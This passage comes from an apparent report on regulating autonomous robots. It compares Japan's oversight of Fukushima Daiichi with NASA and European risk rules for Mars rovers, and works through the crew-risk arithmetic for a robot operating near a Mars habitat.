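Japan regulates Fukushima Daiichi under special rules for damaged plants. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) designated it a "specified nuclear facility" in November 2012, and TEPCO must follow an implementation plan that the NRA approved in August 2013. TEPCO needs NRA approval for significant changes to the plan, and the NRA inspects important equipment before TEPCO uses it.

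The NRA expects the plan to reduce the risk of the whole site, so it can weigh the danger of a retrieval job against that of leaving the debris in place, much as ALARP requires. The process suits the arm in Unit 2 because TEPCO can describe its equipment, route and recovery methods beforehand. For a robot that planned its own route, TEPCO would probably instead have to describe the limits on what the robot could do and provide evidence that it would stay within them.

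### When the main loss is the mission

Space agencies can accept autonomy on weaker evidence when nobody is at risk. NASA places uncrewed missions in four risk classes, from A, for those it most needs to succeed, to D, where it accepts more risk to save money. European space standards rate the loss of a mission as "critical", one level below "catastrophic", which covers the loss of life. Engineers then set the development standard for software by the worst failure it could contribute to.

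Neither system requires the agency to prove that an autonomous function is as safe as reasonably practicable. The agency bears most of the loss, so it can decide that the science is worth the risk. JPL made that choice when it let Perseverance cross the featureless ground near Lookout Hill and when it flew Ingenuity for the last time. It also introduced AutoNav in stages and checks each drive on a digital twin, but these precautions protect the rover rather than the public. The exceptions are the launch, when an accident could spread a rover's plutonium, and planetary protection, where harm could extend beyond the mission.

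The benefit of autonomy is also easier to establish on Mars than at a nuclear site. Nobody can steer a rover there from Earth in real time, so the realistic alternatives to an autonomous rover are a much slower one or none. For the glovebox, people and remote control are both available, so the AI has to be compared with both.

### What a crew would change

With a crew on Mars, a robot's failure could kill someone, and agencies would have to apply their rules for human spaceflight. NASA requires a crewed spacecraft to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe, and to let the crew override its automation where that is safe. The European safety standard requires that no two independent failures together can cause a catastrophe. Perseverance's path planner and clearance check share a computer and a map, so a similar pair could not easily count as two independent protections.

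The sum for the glovebox shows how demanding this would be. Suppose a robot makes 200 runs a year near a crew's habitat for 500 days, or about 274 runs. As before, engineers assume that it heads for a collision every time and that its guard fails once in 1,000 demands. If one collision in 100 broke the habitat and killed the crew, the chance of losing them to this robot would be

274 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0027

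or about 1 in 365. NASA required the companies that fly astronauts to the International Space Station to keep the risk of losing a crew below 1 in 270 for a whole mission, from all causes. One robot would use up about three-quarters of that. Engineers would need better guards, a stronger habitat or a rule that keeps the robot away from it.

A crew would also make some of the premises easier to satisfy. An astronaut nearby could watch the robot without a signal delay, stop it in seconds and sometimes repair it, so supervised autonomy and remote control would both become possible on Mars. But astronauts have little spare time, and going outside to rescue a robot would endanger them. As at a nuclear site, the safety case would have to include that risk as well as the risk from the robot's failure.
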